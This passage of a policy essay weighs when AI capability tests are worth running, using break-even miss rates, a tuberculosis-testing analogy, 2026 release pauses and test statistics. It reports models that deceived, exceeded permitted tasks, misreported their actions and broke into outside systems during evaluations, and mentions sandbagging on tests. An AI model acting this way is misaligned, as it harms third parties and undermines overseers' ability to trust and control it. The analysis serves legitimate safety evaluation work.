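The argument about upper bounds is less convincing, because nobody needs proof that a model is harmless. In the high-stakes example, a pass has to lower the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%, which takes a good test but not a perfect one. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse by people if the testers were better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, for example because they had a version without safety training. The testers would lose this advantage if someone stole or published the model's weights, the numbers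 that make up the trained model. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, which might use abilities no tester had found or deliberately do badly on a test.

Halting by default also does harm when the model is safe. If withholding a safe model caused a loss of 12 instead of 1, releasing untested would be the better fallback even in the high-stakes example, and the break-even miss rate would be 88.7% instead of 7.6%. Much of the disagreement about weak tests is therefore about how the harm of withholding a safe model compares with that of releasing an unsafe one, or about what developers would do without a test, and better data on error rates wouldn't resolve it.

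### A more accurate test with no effect on deaths

Tuberculosis testing is an example of people improving a test without asking what would happen in its absence. The most common test on sputum was smear microscopy, which misses many cases. In 2010 the World Health Organization endorsed Xpert MTB/RIF, a molecular test that trials had shown to be faster, with fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, molecular tests detect 73% to 91% of the cases that a laboratory culture finds and give false alarms for only 2% to 4% of people without the disease. But later trials found that introducing Xpert had no effect on illness or death.

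Cassidy and Manski (2019), in *Tuberculosis diagnosis and treatment under uncertainty*, built a model to help explain why. A clinician decides whether to order a test and whether to treat the patient, with or without a result. The clinician is unsure how common tuberculosis is among patients of a particular kind and how accurate each test is for them. For some groups of patients, the best choice may be to treat without testing, even after the better test arrives. In a summary for a think tank, the Center for Global Development's *Managing “Deep” Uncertainty in Global Health*, they suggest that this "may partly explain" the disappointing trials. (They also recommend varying testing and treatment at random among similar patients, which limits large errors, an aim it shares with the minimax-regret rule.)

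If doctors would treat these patients anyway, a better test would not help. Similarly, in the high-stakes AI example, cutting the miss rate from 20% to 10% would not help a developer who is free to withhold the system, because both rates are above the 7.6% limit.

Doctors call treatment without laboratory evidence "empiric". *Empiric tuberculosis treatment in South African primary health care facilities* describes it as appropriate if the disease is likely, the tests aren't sensitive enough, or the consequences of not treating are serious. In the notation for AI models, these conditions correspond to a high p, a high β and a large D.

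Clinicians often start TB treatment without a positive test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) discusses a Ugandan study of HIV-positive patients with negative smear tests. Of the 90 who started treatment, 18 had a positive Xpert result, 22 had a negative one and 50 had no Xpert test, although it was available. *Mortality in the first six months among HIV-positive and HIV-negative patients* describes another group, in which 135 of the 331 patients who started treatment did so without laboratory confirmation.

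Doctors may have good reason to treat a patient despite a negative result. Decroo and colleagues estimate that 17% of the Ugandan patients had tuberculosis before any Xpert test. Given the accuracy range for molecular tests, a negative result would reduce that to between 1.8% and 5.4%. A doctor who thought treatment worthwhile at a 1% risk would treat the patient either way. The true risk after a negative result is probably higher, because Xpert is less sensitive in people with HIV.

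There are other explanations for the trial results. A separate commentary from the Center for Global Development attributes them to conditions in ordinary clinics, since Xpert needs constant electricity and air conditioning and performed well below its early results. A Ugandan study, *Empiric tuberculosis treatment and 12-month mortality among sputum GeneXpert-negative adults*, places more emphasis on the many HIV-positive patients whose disease Xpert still misses.

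*Factors associated with tuberculosis treatment initiation among bacteriologically negative individuals*, a meta-analysis of patients who had tested negative, found that doctors were substantially less likely to treat after a negative Xpert result than after a negative result from the older smear test. That counts against any theory in which Xpert changed nothing. It may also help explain why Xpert's extra accuracy did so little, because a miss does more harm when the doctor trusts the result. Doctors still treated some patients whose disease the smear test missed.

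So Cassidy and Manski have probably explained part of the puzzle. Their model shows that treating without a test can be the best choice, but it doesn't show how many clinicians in the trials were in that position.

### When no result changes the action

If nobody would act differently whatever the test found, the test has only a cost. In the October 2026 working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito prove this for companies that keep evaluating an AI agent after putting it to work. In their model, evaluation helps only by guiding repairs. If a company can't make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, its expected loss from failures is the same with and without evaluation. The evaluation program's net value is then minus its cost, however often the company evaluates and however many sessions it reviews. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a company can't judge its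 evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

This is the paper's first proposition, a result about a model of a company. The paper uses data from 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI interviewer to estimate how much reviewers differ and how fast the agent changes, but not what evaluation is worth.

In the high-stakes example, a developer who has already decided to withhold the model, or to release it, wastes 0.05 by testing it.

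Acting on a poor test can increase the expected loss much more than ignoring it. If the miss rate is 20%, a developer who would withhold the system without a test, but releases it if it passes, increases the expected loss by 1.24. A developer who is free to disregard the result, and does so when the test is poor, loses at most the cost of the test. The large losses occur when a rule, promise or habit leads the developer to release every system that passes.

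A test that can't change the release might still have other benefits. Barnett and Thiergart mention better scientific understanding of AI, early warning about jobs that AI may automate, and shared evidence for debates about regulation. An analyst who values these benefits can subtract their value from c.

### What would developers do without a test?

Developers rarely say what they would do with an untested model, so outsiders must infer it from their conduct. Two events in 2026 seem to suggest opposite answers. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs how it handles dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.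 In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the results of internal tests.

Anthropic's decision looks lax and OpenAI's looks cautious. But both suggest that the fallback was to go ahead.

Anthropic's old pledge made pausing the default for a developer without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the default depends on the competition. One reasonable argument for this is that D includes only the harm that a release adds. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, so that D in the high-stakes example is 5 instead of 100. Releasing untested then has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the 0.9 from withholding, and the break-even miss rate rises from 7.6% to 72%. But every developer can reason the same way about every other, and if they all release, the full harm happens anyway.

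The February change is only indirect evidence about testing. The pledge was about development without adequate safeguards, and a company could drop it and still refuse to release a model it hadn't tested.

OpenAI's tests clearly changed what the company did. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. These tests mainly measured how the model behaves, whereas a capability test measures what it can do, but the decision has the same structure. OpenAI had planned a launch and stopped it because of a bad result, whereas a company that withheld models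 by default would not have needed a bad result to hold the model back.

That reading has a weakness, because OpenAI may have made the October date conditional on good results from the start. OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Withholding the model therefore caused a fairly short delay, which makes W smaller than it would be if OpenAI had abandoned that line of models.

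Anthropic had changed its position by November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also moved early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step and said no safety risk had prompted it. He also admitted that launch setbacks had been costly, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

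This is better evidence about the fallback than either of the earlier events, since Anthropic was holding models back without pointing to a failed test. While the pause lasts, a test that would allow a new model to be released has to produce better results than withholding it. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, and its fallback may well change again, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing AI development but still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes plans for a policy on the speed of research, which might make the fallback more predictable.

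Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or other outsiders. If the law banned the release of untested models, every developer would have to withhold a model that had not been tested. That would suit the high-stakes example, in which withholding is the right default. In the low-stakes example, withholding would lose 0.99, while a test that flagged 10% of safe models and missed every dangerous one would lose only about 0.35. Even that test would be worth running, because it would allow most safe models to be released.

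### Releasing with safeguards

A third action is to release the model with safeguards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safeguards leave 5% of the risk and cost 0.3 per model, whether the model is dangerous or safe. Everything else is as in the high-stakes example. Safeguarding every model without a test reduces the expected harm from 10 to 0.5, and adding the cost of the safeguards gives 0.8. This is less than the 0.9 from withholding every model, so safeguarding every model becomes the fallback.

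Now suppose a developer uses a test to decide which models need the safeguards. Flagged models get them, and models that pass go out without them. The expected loss is

0.1 × [100β + 5.3(1 − β)] + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 9.47β + 0.607

The 5.3 is the loss from a dangerous model with safeguards, made up of 5 in remaining harm and 0.3 in cost. The expected loss equals 0.8 at a miss rate of about 2.0%, so the test is worth running only if its miss rate is lower than that. Without the option of safeguards, the limit was 7.6%.

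If the alternative to testing is releasing every model with good safeguards, the test must miss fewer dangerous models to be worthwhile, because it prevents less loss. When the alternative was withholding, each safe model that passed avoided a loss of 1. Now it avoids only the loss of 0.3 that safeguards would have caused. Safe models that pass make up 81% of all models, so the average benefit is 0.243 per model, or 0.193 after subtracting 0.05 for the test itself. A miss does nearly as much damage as before, because the dangerous model is released without safeguards. Each percentage point of misses adds a loss of about 0.095, so the benefit falls to zero at a miss rate of 2.0%.

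Cheaper safeguards make the limit even stricter. If they cost 0.1 instead of 0.3, the test could miss only about 0.3% of dangerous models, and if they cost less than roughly 0.06, no test would be worth running. Zhang and Esposito describe the same extreme for repairs, in which a company that can fix everything at no cost doesn't need an evaluation to find out what to fix.

More effective safeguards hardly change the limit. If they left 1% of the risk instead of 5%, the limit would still be about 2.0%. Their effectiveness matters mainly for choosing the fallback. If safeguards left more than 6% of the risk, withholding every model would be better than safeguarding every model.

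The developer doesn't have to use the test in this way, however. A flag could instead lead to withholding, and the developer could safeguard even the models that pass:

| After a pass | After a flag | Expected loss | Break-even miss rate against safeguarding every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | Safeguard | 9.47β + 0.607 | 2.0% |
| Release without safeguards | Withhold | 10β + 0.14 | 6.6% |
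| Safeguard | Withhold | 0.53β + 0.383 | 78.7% |

In the last row, the test can miss many more dangerous models because the ones it misses still have safeguards. A test that misses 20% of dangerous models is far too weak to decide which models can do without safeguards, but using it to decide which models are too dangerous even with safeguards reduces the expected loss from 0.8 to about 0.49. A model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, and a flagged model has a 47% chance. In this example, safeguarding is the best action when that chance is between about 0.3% and 11.7%, so the developer should safeguard a model that passes and withhold one that is flagged.

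Roughly speaking, a miss at CB-1, the first of Anthropic's two biological capability levels, is particularly harmful because the model can be released without the expanded biological safeguards. After a miss at CB-2, the model still has those safeguards, provided that the test flagged it at CB-1.

All of this depends on knowing how much risk the safeguards leave, and in the example, the fallback changes between 5% and 6%. To test its safeguards more thoroughly, Anthropic set a goal in February of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic reported in October that it had met the goal with an automated system. Matching the participants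 helps Anthropic find weaknesses to fix, but it doesn't measure what share of the risk remains.

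## How large are the risk, the cost of withholding and the cost of testing?

Besides the error rates, the break-even calculation needs the probability, before testing, that the model is dangerous, the loss from releasing a dangerous model, the loss from withholding a safe one, and the cost of the test. The probability is mostly guesswork, but experts have estimated how much AI could add to the risk of an epidemic, and developers have disclosed how long some of their delays lasted.

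### What experts expect from AI and epidemics

The most useful numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments in a written test held in early 2026.

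Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the condition has been met, so the experts should now believe the 1.5% estimate.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt that. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the same institute questioned 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had met the condition. The survey covered a broader event, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including laboratory accidents. The median was again 0.3%. The two panels were different people, so the comparison is loose, but the first panel may have given too much weight to a written test. A quarter of the later panel gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more.

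Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research group GovAI, estimates the risk by multiplying the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try, and the chance that the virus would spread. If AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack, the annual probability in the model of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti puts the difference at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion (roughly $8.3 million per death).

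Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed his work and gave somewhat lower figures than his. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, with 6,000 extra deaths a year.

Either set of figures needs caution, because an expected loss is a mean and Righetti's central estimates are medians. His median with AI's help is 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, as is common for products of many uncertain factors, the mean is about four times the median. The added loss would then be closer to $400 billion a year than $100 billion.

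### From an annual risk to one model's release

None of these figures is D, the loss from releasing one dangerous model. They describe a year in a world where the capability exists, whoever supplied it. To get from one to the other, multiply:

D = annual loss added by the capability × share due to this release × years for which the release matters

Suppose the capability adds $100 billion of risk a year, this release accounts for 20% of that, and it matters for six months, after which rivals would have offered the same help. D is then $10 billion. The $100 billion comes from Righetti, but the 20% and the six months are assumptions, and D depends heavily on them. The release might account for only 1% of the added risk if equally capable models are already public, or nearly all of it if it is the first model of its kind and has no effective safeguards.

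The calculation also assumes that the capability causes the extra risk. The experts in the institute's first survey imagined a world in which AI matched leading virologists. Such a world would probably also have better AI tools of every kind, so some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may have other causes.

The median expert in that survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Those safeguards would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk, but a developer controls only some of them.

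It would be easy to count the prior twice here. The 1.5% is already conditional on AI having the capability, so it belongs in D. The chance that this particular model has the capability is accounted for in p. D is too small if it includes only epidemics started by lone attackers. Righetti leaves out anthrax and attacks by states, for example, and cyberattacks would need separate estimates.

### How likely is a model to be dangerous before anyone tests it?

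Forecasters expected AI to reach high scores on the virology test later than it did, and they expected it to help novices in a real laboratory more than it did.

A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for biology, revealed the second mistake. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to culture human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had several AI models from summer 2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecasts had been 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet-only group.

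So a model may do as well as experts on written tests and still give novices no detectable help in the lab. If "dangerous" means able to help novices in the lab, a high score on a written test is weak evidence for a high prior. But the trial is old by the standards of AI, and its result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

The trial is also relevant to D. When Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the panel's median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase is a third of the one the first panel associated with the virology test.

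The prior also depends on which level of danger the test is for. OpenAI announced on August 7 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and by September 1 it had concluded that the model had reached that level. The prior that the next model in that line would reach the same level must have been close to 100%, while 1% might be reasonable for a level far beyond anything the previous model could do. A developer can't get a better number by counting how many of its past models were dangerous, because that count depends on the same fallible tests.

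### How long do delays last?

The best evidence on the cost of withholding is the series of pauses in 2026. OpenAI described some of its pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports the end of a later OpenAI pause, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers that company's spring and summer.

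| Developer | What it held up | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release, after an incident in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | "Several weeks" |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after an incident in September | Until October 1 |
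| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments, from April | About a month |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments, after incidents it reported in July | Several weeks |

These pauses are imperfect evidence for W, because most held up training rather than a release, and no developer later declared the alarm about its model false. The closest match is probably the nearly two months between OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its successor. Two to eight weeks seems a fair range for a model that the developer withholds and then replaces or fixes, though Anthropic's pause on general releases, which began in November, could last longer.

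The simple model assigns no loss to a correct flag. With such a short delay, that is right only if the developer uses the time to remove the danger or build safeguards against it. If the developer waits eight weeks and then releases the same AI model, it has only postponed the harm.

### Why weekly revenue is the wrong measure

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $630 million a week, or $5 billion over eight weeks, but an eight-week delay would not necessarily cost that much.

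But the company keeps selling its existing models during the delay. It loses only the extra revenue from the new model, less the cost of the computing to serve it, and some customers will buy later. Assuming the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the company would forgo about $0.5 billion over an eight-week delay.

The developer's true loss may be greater, because a customer who switches to a rival may never return. The rival's gain offsets most of this extra loss for society, and the customer still gets a model, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

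Revenue also leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. If a firm pays $100 for work that is worth $300 to it, a delay costs the firm $200 that the developer's revenue doesn't include. Some benefits also go to people who aren't customers. While testing Astra, OpenAI found previously unknown flaws in a widely used kind of browser software and began reporting them to the maintainers. In a later exercise, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs rely on. Outside defenders can't use a model to find such flaws while it is withheld.

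If users and everyone else lose as much as the developer does, W is about $1 billion for an eight-week delay and $0.25 billion for a two-week delay. It rises to about $2.5 billion for an eight-week delay to a model that would have raised revenue by 25%.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

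### What does a test cost?

The cost of running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, depends mainly on how rare the dangerous behavior is. Kaur gives a formula for the number of prompts a tester needs if none of them produces harm. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%. About 480 harmless answers would then be strong enough evidence to justify release in the high-stakes example, before counting the cost of the test. If both rates were a thousand times lower, the tester would need about 480,000. At an assumed $1 per prompt for running and grading, the test would cost about $480 in the first case and $480,000 in the second.

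Expert red-teaming can cost less than getting the same evidence from individual prompts. If dangerous models respond harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, a single exercise that finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful response. If they respond harmfully to one in 100,000, it provides as much as about 440,000 such prompts.

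Human trials are expensive by the standards of social science but not of AI companies. Active Site's trial took 1,224 participant-weeks. At an assumed $3,000 per participant-week for pay, laboratory space and materials, a similar trial would cost $3.7 million, about 0.4% of a W of $1 billion.

Time is a much bigger cost. Suppose a release has to wait t weeks for a test, and the developer would withhold a flagged model for T weeks. Waiting causes a loss only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W × t/T. Dividing by (1 − p)W, as the definition of k requires, leaves

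k = t/T + (direct cost of the test) / ((1 − p)W)

If a flagged model would be off the market for eight weeks, one week of testing makes k at least 12.5%. An eight-week trial that starts only when the model is otherwise ready makes k 100%. Such a trial isn't worth running, however accurate it is, because everyone has already waited the full eight weeks it was supposed to avoid.

Developers can save time by testing while they do other work on the release, or by testing an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version may lack abilities that the final one has, so testing it leads to more misses.

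### Harm caused by the tests themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate excludes staff time, the paused training and whatever the victims spent.

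Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, though some of that activity may not have come from tests. Anthropic reported three incidents in July in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during outside evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing.

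Anthropic's models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used on released models at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. A capability test can therefore cause harm that a normal release would not, and this harm belongs in c.

It also means that c depends on p. The abilities that make a model dangerous to release also make it dangerous to test, so the expected cost of testing is higher for the models that most need it. Precautions add to that cost. OpenAI estimates the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors.

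With W at $1 billion, p at 20% and T at eight weeks, one week of waiting costs $100 million. If one in 100 rounds of testing caused such an incident, each incident would have to do $10 billion of damage for the average damage per round to equal the cost of that week. Nothing disclosed about the Hugging Face breach suggests damage on that scale. More capable models could do more damage, so testers shouldn't rely on this comparison for long.

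### Whose losses count?

So far D and W have included everybody's losses, but a developer may count only its own.

A company's share of D is limited because it can't lose more than it is worth. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central figure for one that takes off, would cause a loss of about $21 trillion at $8.3 million per death. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites media reports that put Anthropic's likely market value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Even if such an epidemic wiped out Anthropic's entire value, its owners would bear less than a tenth of the loss. They might bear none of it if nobody could trace the attack to the model.

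Anthropic has acknowledged some of this to prospective investors, telling them that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure and that its models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) adds that the company expects it could be sued over harm its models cause, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. The blogger Mowshowitz's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

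Suppose, for illustration, that the developer in the high-stakes example bears 2% of the harm from a bad release and 40% of both the cost of withholding and the cost of the test. Everyone else bears the rest, and the regulator counts the full harm and both full costs. The prior and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

| | Developer | Public outside the company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 98 | 100 |
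| W | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| c | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Stakes ratio, R | 0.56 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| Fallback action | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Break-even miss rate, β\* | 72% | 4.7% | 7.6% |

The developer would therefore see a test that misses 20% of dangerous models as well worth running, while the regulator and the public would rather withhold the model.

Liability would narrow the gap by raising the developer's share of D. Competition widens the gap because losing customers to a rival raises the developer's W much more than society's. Regulators may also depart from the ideal in the last column, since voters are more likely to notice a disaster than a two-month delay in releasing a useful product.

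### A range for each input

The ranges in the table are for a biological capability test and a decision maker who counts everyone's losses. They are not confidence intervals. D covers six months, and W includes equal losses to the developer and to everyone else. The low value of D/W uses a small D and a large W, and the high value uses a large D and a small W.

The low, middle and high values of the relative test cost all use the middle values of p and W. The low value is for a $1 million test that doesn't delay the release, the middle value is for a $5 million test that delays it by a week, and the high value is for an eight-week human trial, half of which overlaps with other work.

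The share of the added risk due to one release has the widest range of any part of D/W and the least evidence. It varies by a factor of 100, while the annual loss varies by a factor of eight and W by a factor of ten. Another survey about epidemics would do little to narrow that range. It would be more useful to learn how much an attacker gains from a new model when older and rival models are already available.

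| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior, p** | 1% | 20% | 80% | Assumed |
| Annual loss added by the capability | $50 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion | Elicited from experts; the high value also assumes a lognormal distribution |
| Share due to this release | 1% | 20% | 100% | Assumed |
| Loss from a dangerous release, D | $0.25 billion | $10 billion | $200 billion | Calculated from the two rows above |
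| Time a safe model is off the market | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | Measured, from the 2026 delays |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 25% | 10% | 10% | Assumed; current revenue is measured |
| Loss from withholding a safe model, W | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.25 billion | Calculated; users' losses are assumed |
| **D/W** | 0.1 | 10 | 800 | Part elicited, part measured, part assumed |
| Time the release waits for the test | None | 1 week | 4 weeks | Assumed; the length of the human trial is measured |
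| **Relative test cost, k** | 0.1% | 13% | 50% | Mostly assumed |

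## How often do capability tests miss a dangerous capability?

Nobody appears to have measured the overall miss rate of a capability test. Doing so would require a set of AI models already known to be dangerous, so that testers could count how many the test missed. No such set exists, and building one would mean having models demonstrate the harmful abilities that people are trying to keep from being used.

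Testers therefore rely on substitutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. The exam has its own error rates, which nobody can check against real attempts to make a pathogen.

Researchers have, however, measured several of the ways a dangerous model can pass testing. The easiest to calculate is the chance that testers miss a capability because they make too few attempts.

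### Too few attempts

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability q on each attempt, it fails any one attempt with probability 1 − q. It fails n independent attempts in a row with probability

(1 − q)^n

If testers flag a model as soon as it succeeds once, this is their miss rate, provided that nothing else goes wrong.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and that no model had finished it before. At a success rate of 30%, a test with one attempt would miss this capability 70% of the time, compared with 17%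 for five attempts and 2.8% for ten.

But after three successes in ten attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 7% to 65%, so q could be far from 30%. If q is 7%, a test of ten attempts would miss the capability about half the time.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, five attempts would all fail only 1% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower, but AISI had warned that this revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network.

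The number of attempts needed rises quickly as success becomes rarer. The high-stakes example had a break-even miss rate of 7.6%. To get below that, testers would need this many attempts:

| Success rate per attempt, q | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 8 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 1% | 257 |
| 0.1% | 2,576 |

Whether a success rate of 1% is dangerous depends on how often the attacker can try. An attacker who runs the model against a hundred poorly defended networks has a 63% chance of getting into at least one, while a novice with a single batch of expensive laboratory materials has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

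Kaur makes the same calculation for benchmarks, assuming that a model passes if it gives no harmful answers at all. These are the resulting miss rates:

| How often the dangerous model answers harmfully | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
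| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. A clean result on it is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, but a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass more often than not. To keep the miss rate below 5%, the number of prompts must be roughly three divided by the harm rate, which means 299 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Kaur assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them, and the true rates for the most serious dangers are mostly unknown.

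A developer can still conclude from 520 harmless answers that the harm rate on prompts like these is probably below 1 in 174. But a model with a rate just below that would give more than 5,000 harmful answers to a million such prompts.

These figures also assume that every prompt is an independent trial. But benchmark writers often reword a modest number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction, which Kaur applies, is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent ones. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the miss rate then rises from 0.5% to about 21%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and prefers a model in which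 the harm rate varies between groups, which gives a miss rate of about 8% on the same figures.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) turns the same reasoning into a statistical test. The tester picks a worrying success rate, then checks whether the results would be unlikely if the model succeeded that often. For example, ten failures in ten attempts rule out a success rate above about 26% with 95% confidence. They don't rule out a rate of 10%, because a model that succeeds that often would still fail all ten attempts 35% of the time.

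Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support claims that a capability was absent. They also describe a procedure in which the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is clear enough. If the capability is absent, the procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average, which would also lower the cost of the test.

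Trials with human participants can be too small in the same way. Suppose a trial about the size of Active Site's gives 75 novices an AI model and another 75 only the internet, and testers flag the model if the difference in success rates is statistically significant. The trial would miss an increase from 5% to 25% only about 6% of the time, but if the model triples the success rate from 5% to 15%, the trial would miss the effect nearly half the time.

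### Weak elicitation

More attempts don't help if the model cannot succeed under the test's conditions. The success rate q depends on both the model and the testing method, so the same model can have a q of zero in one test and a high one in another.

The clearest recent measurements show that tests can miss a capability when the model's budget of tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes, is too small. None of the models that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped each attempt at 10 million would have missed every model that could finish it, however many attempts they made.

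A fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which tend to most resemble a real attack. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work with the firm Irregular, also concludes that testers need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens.

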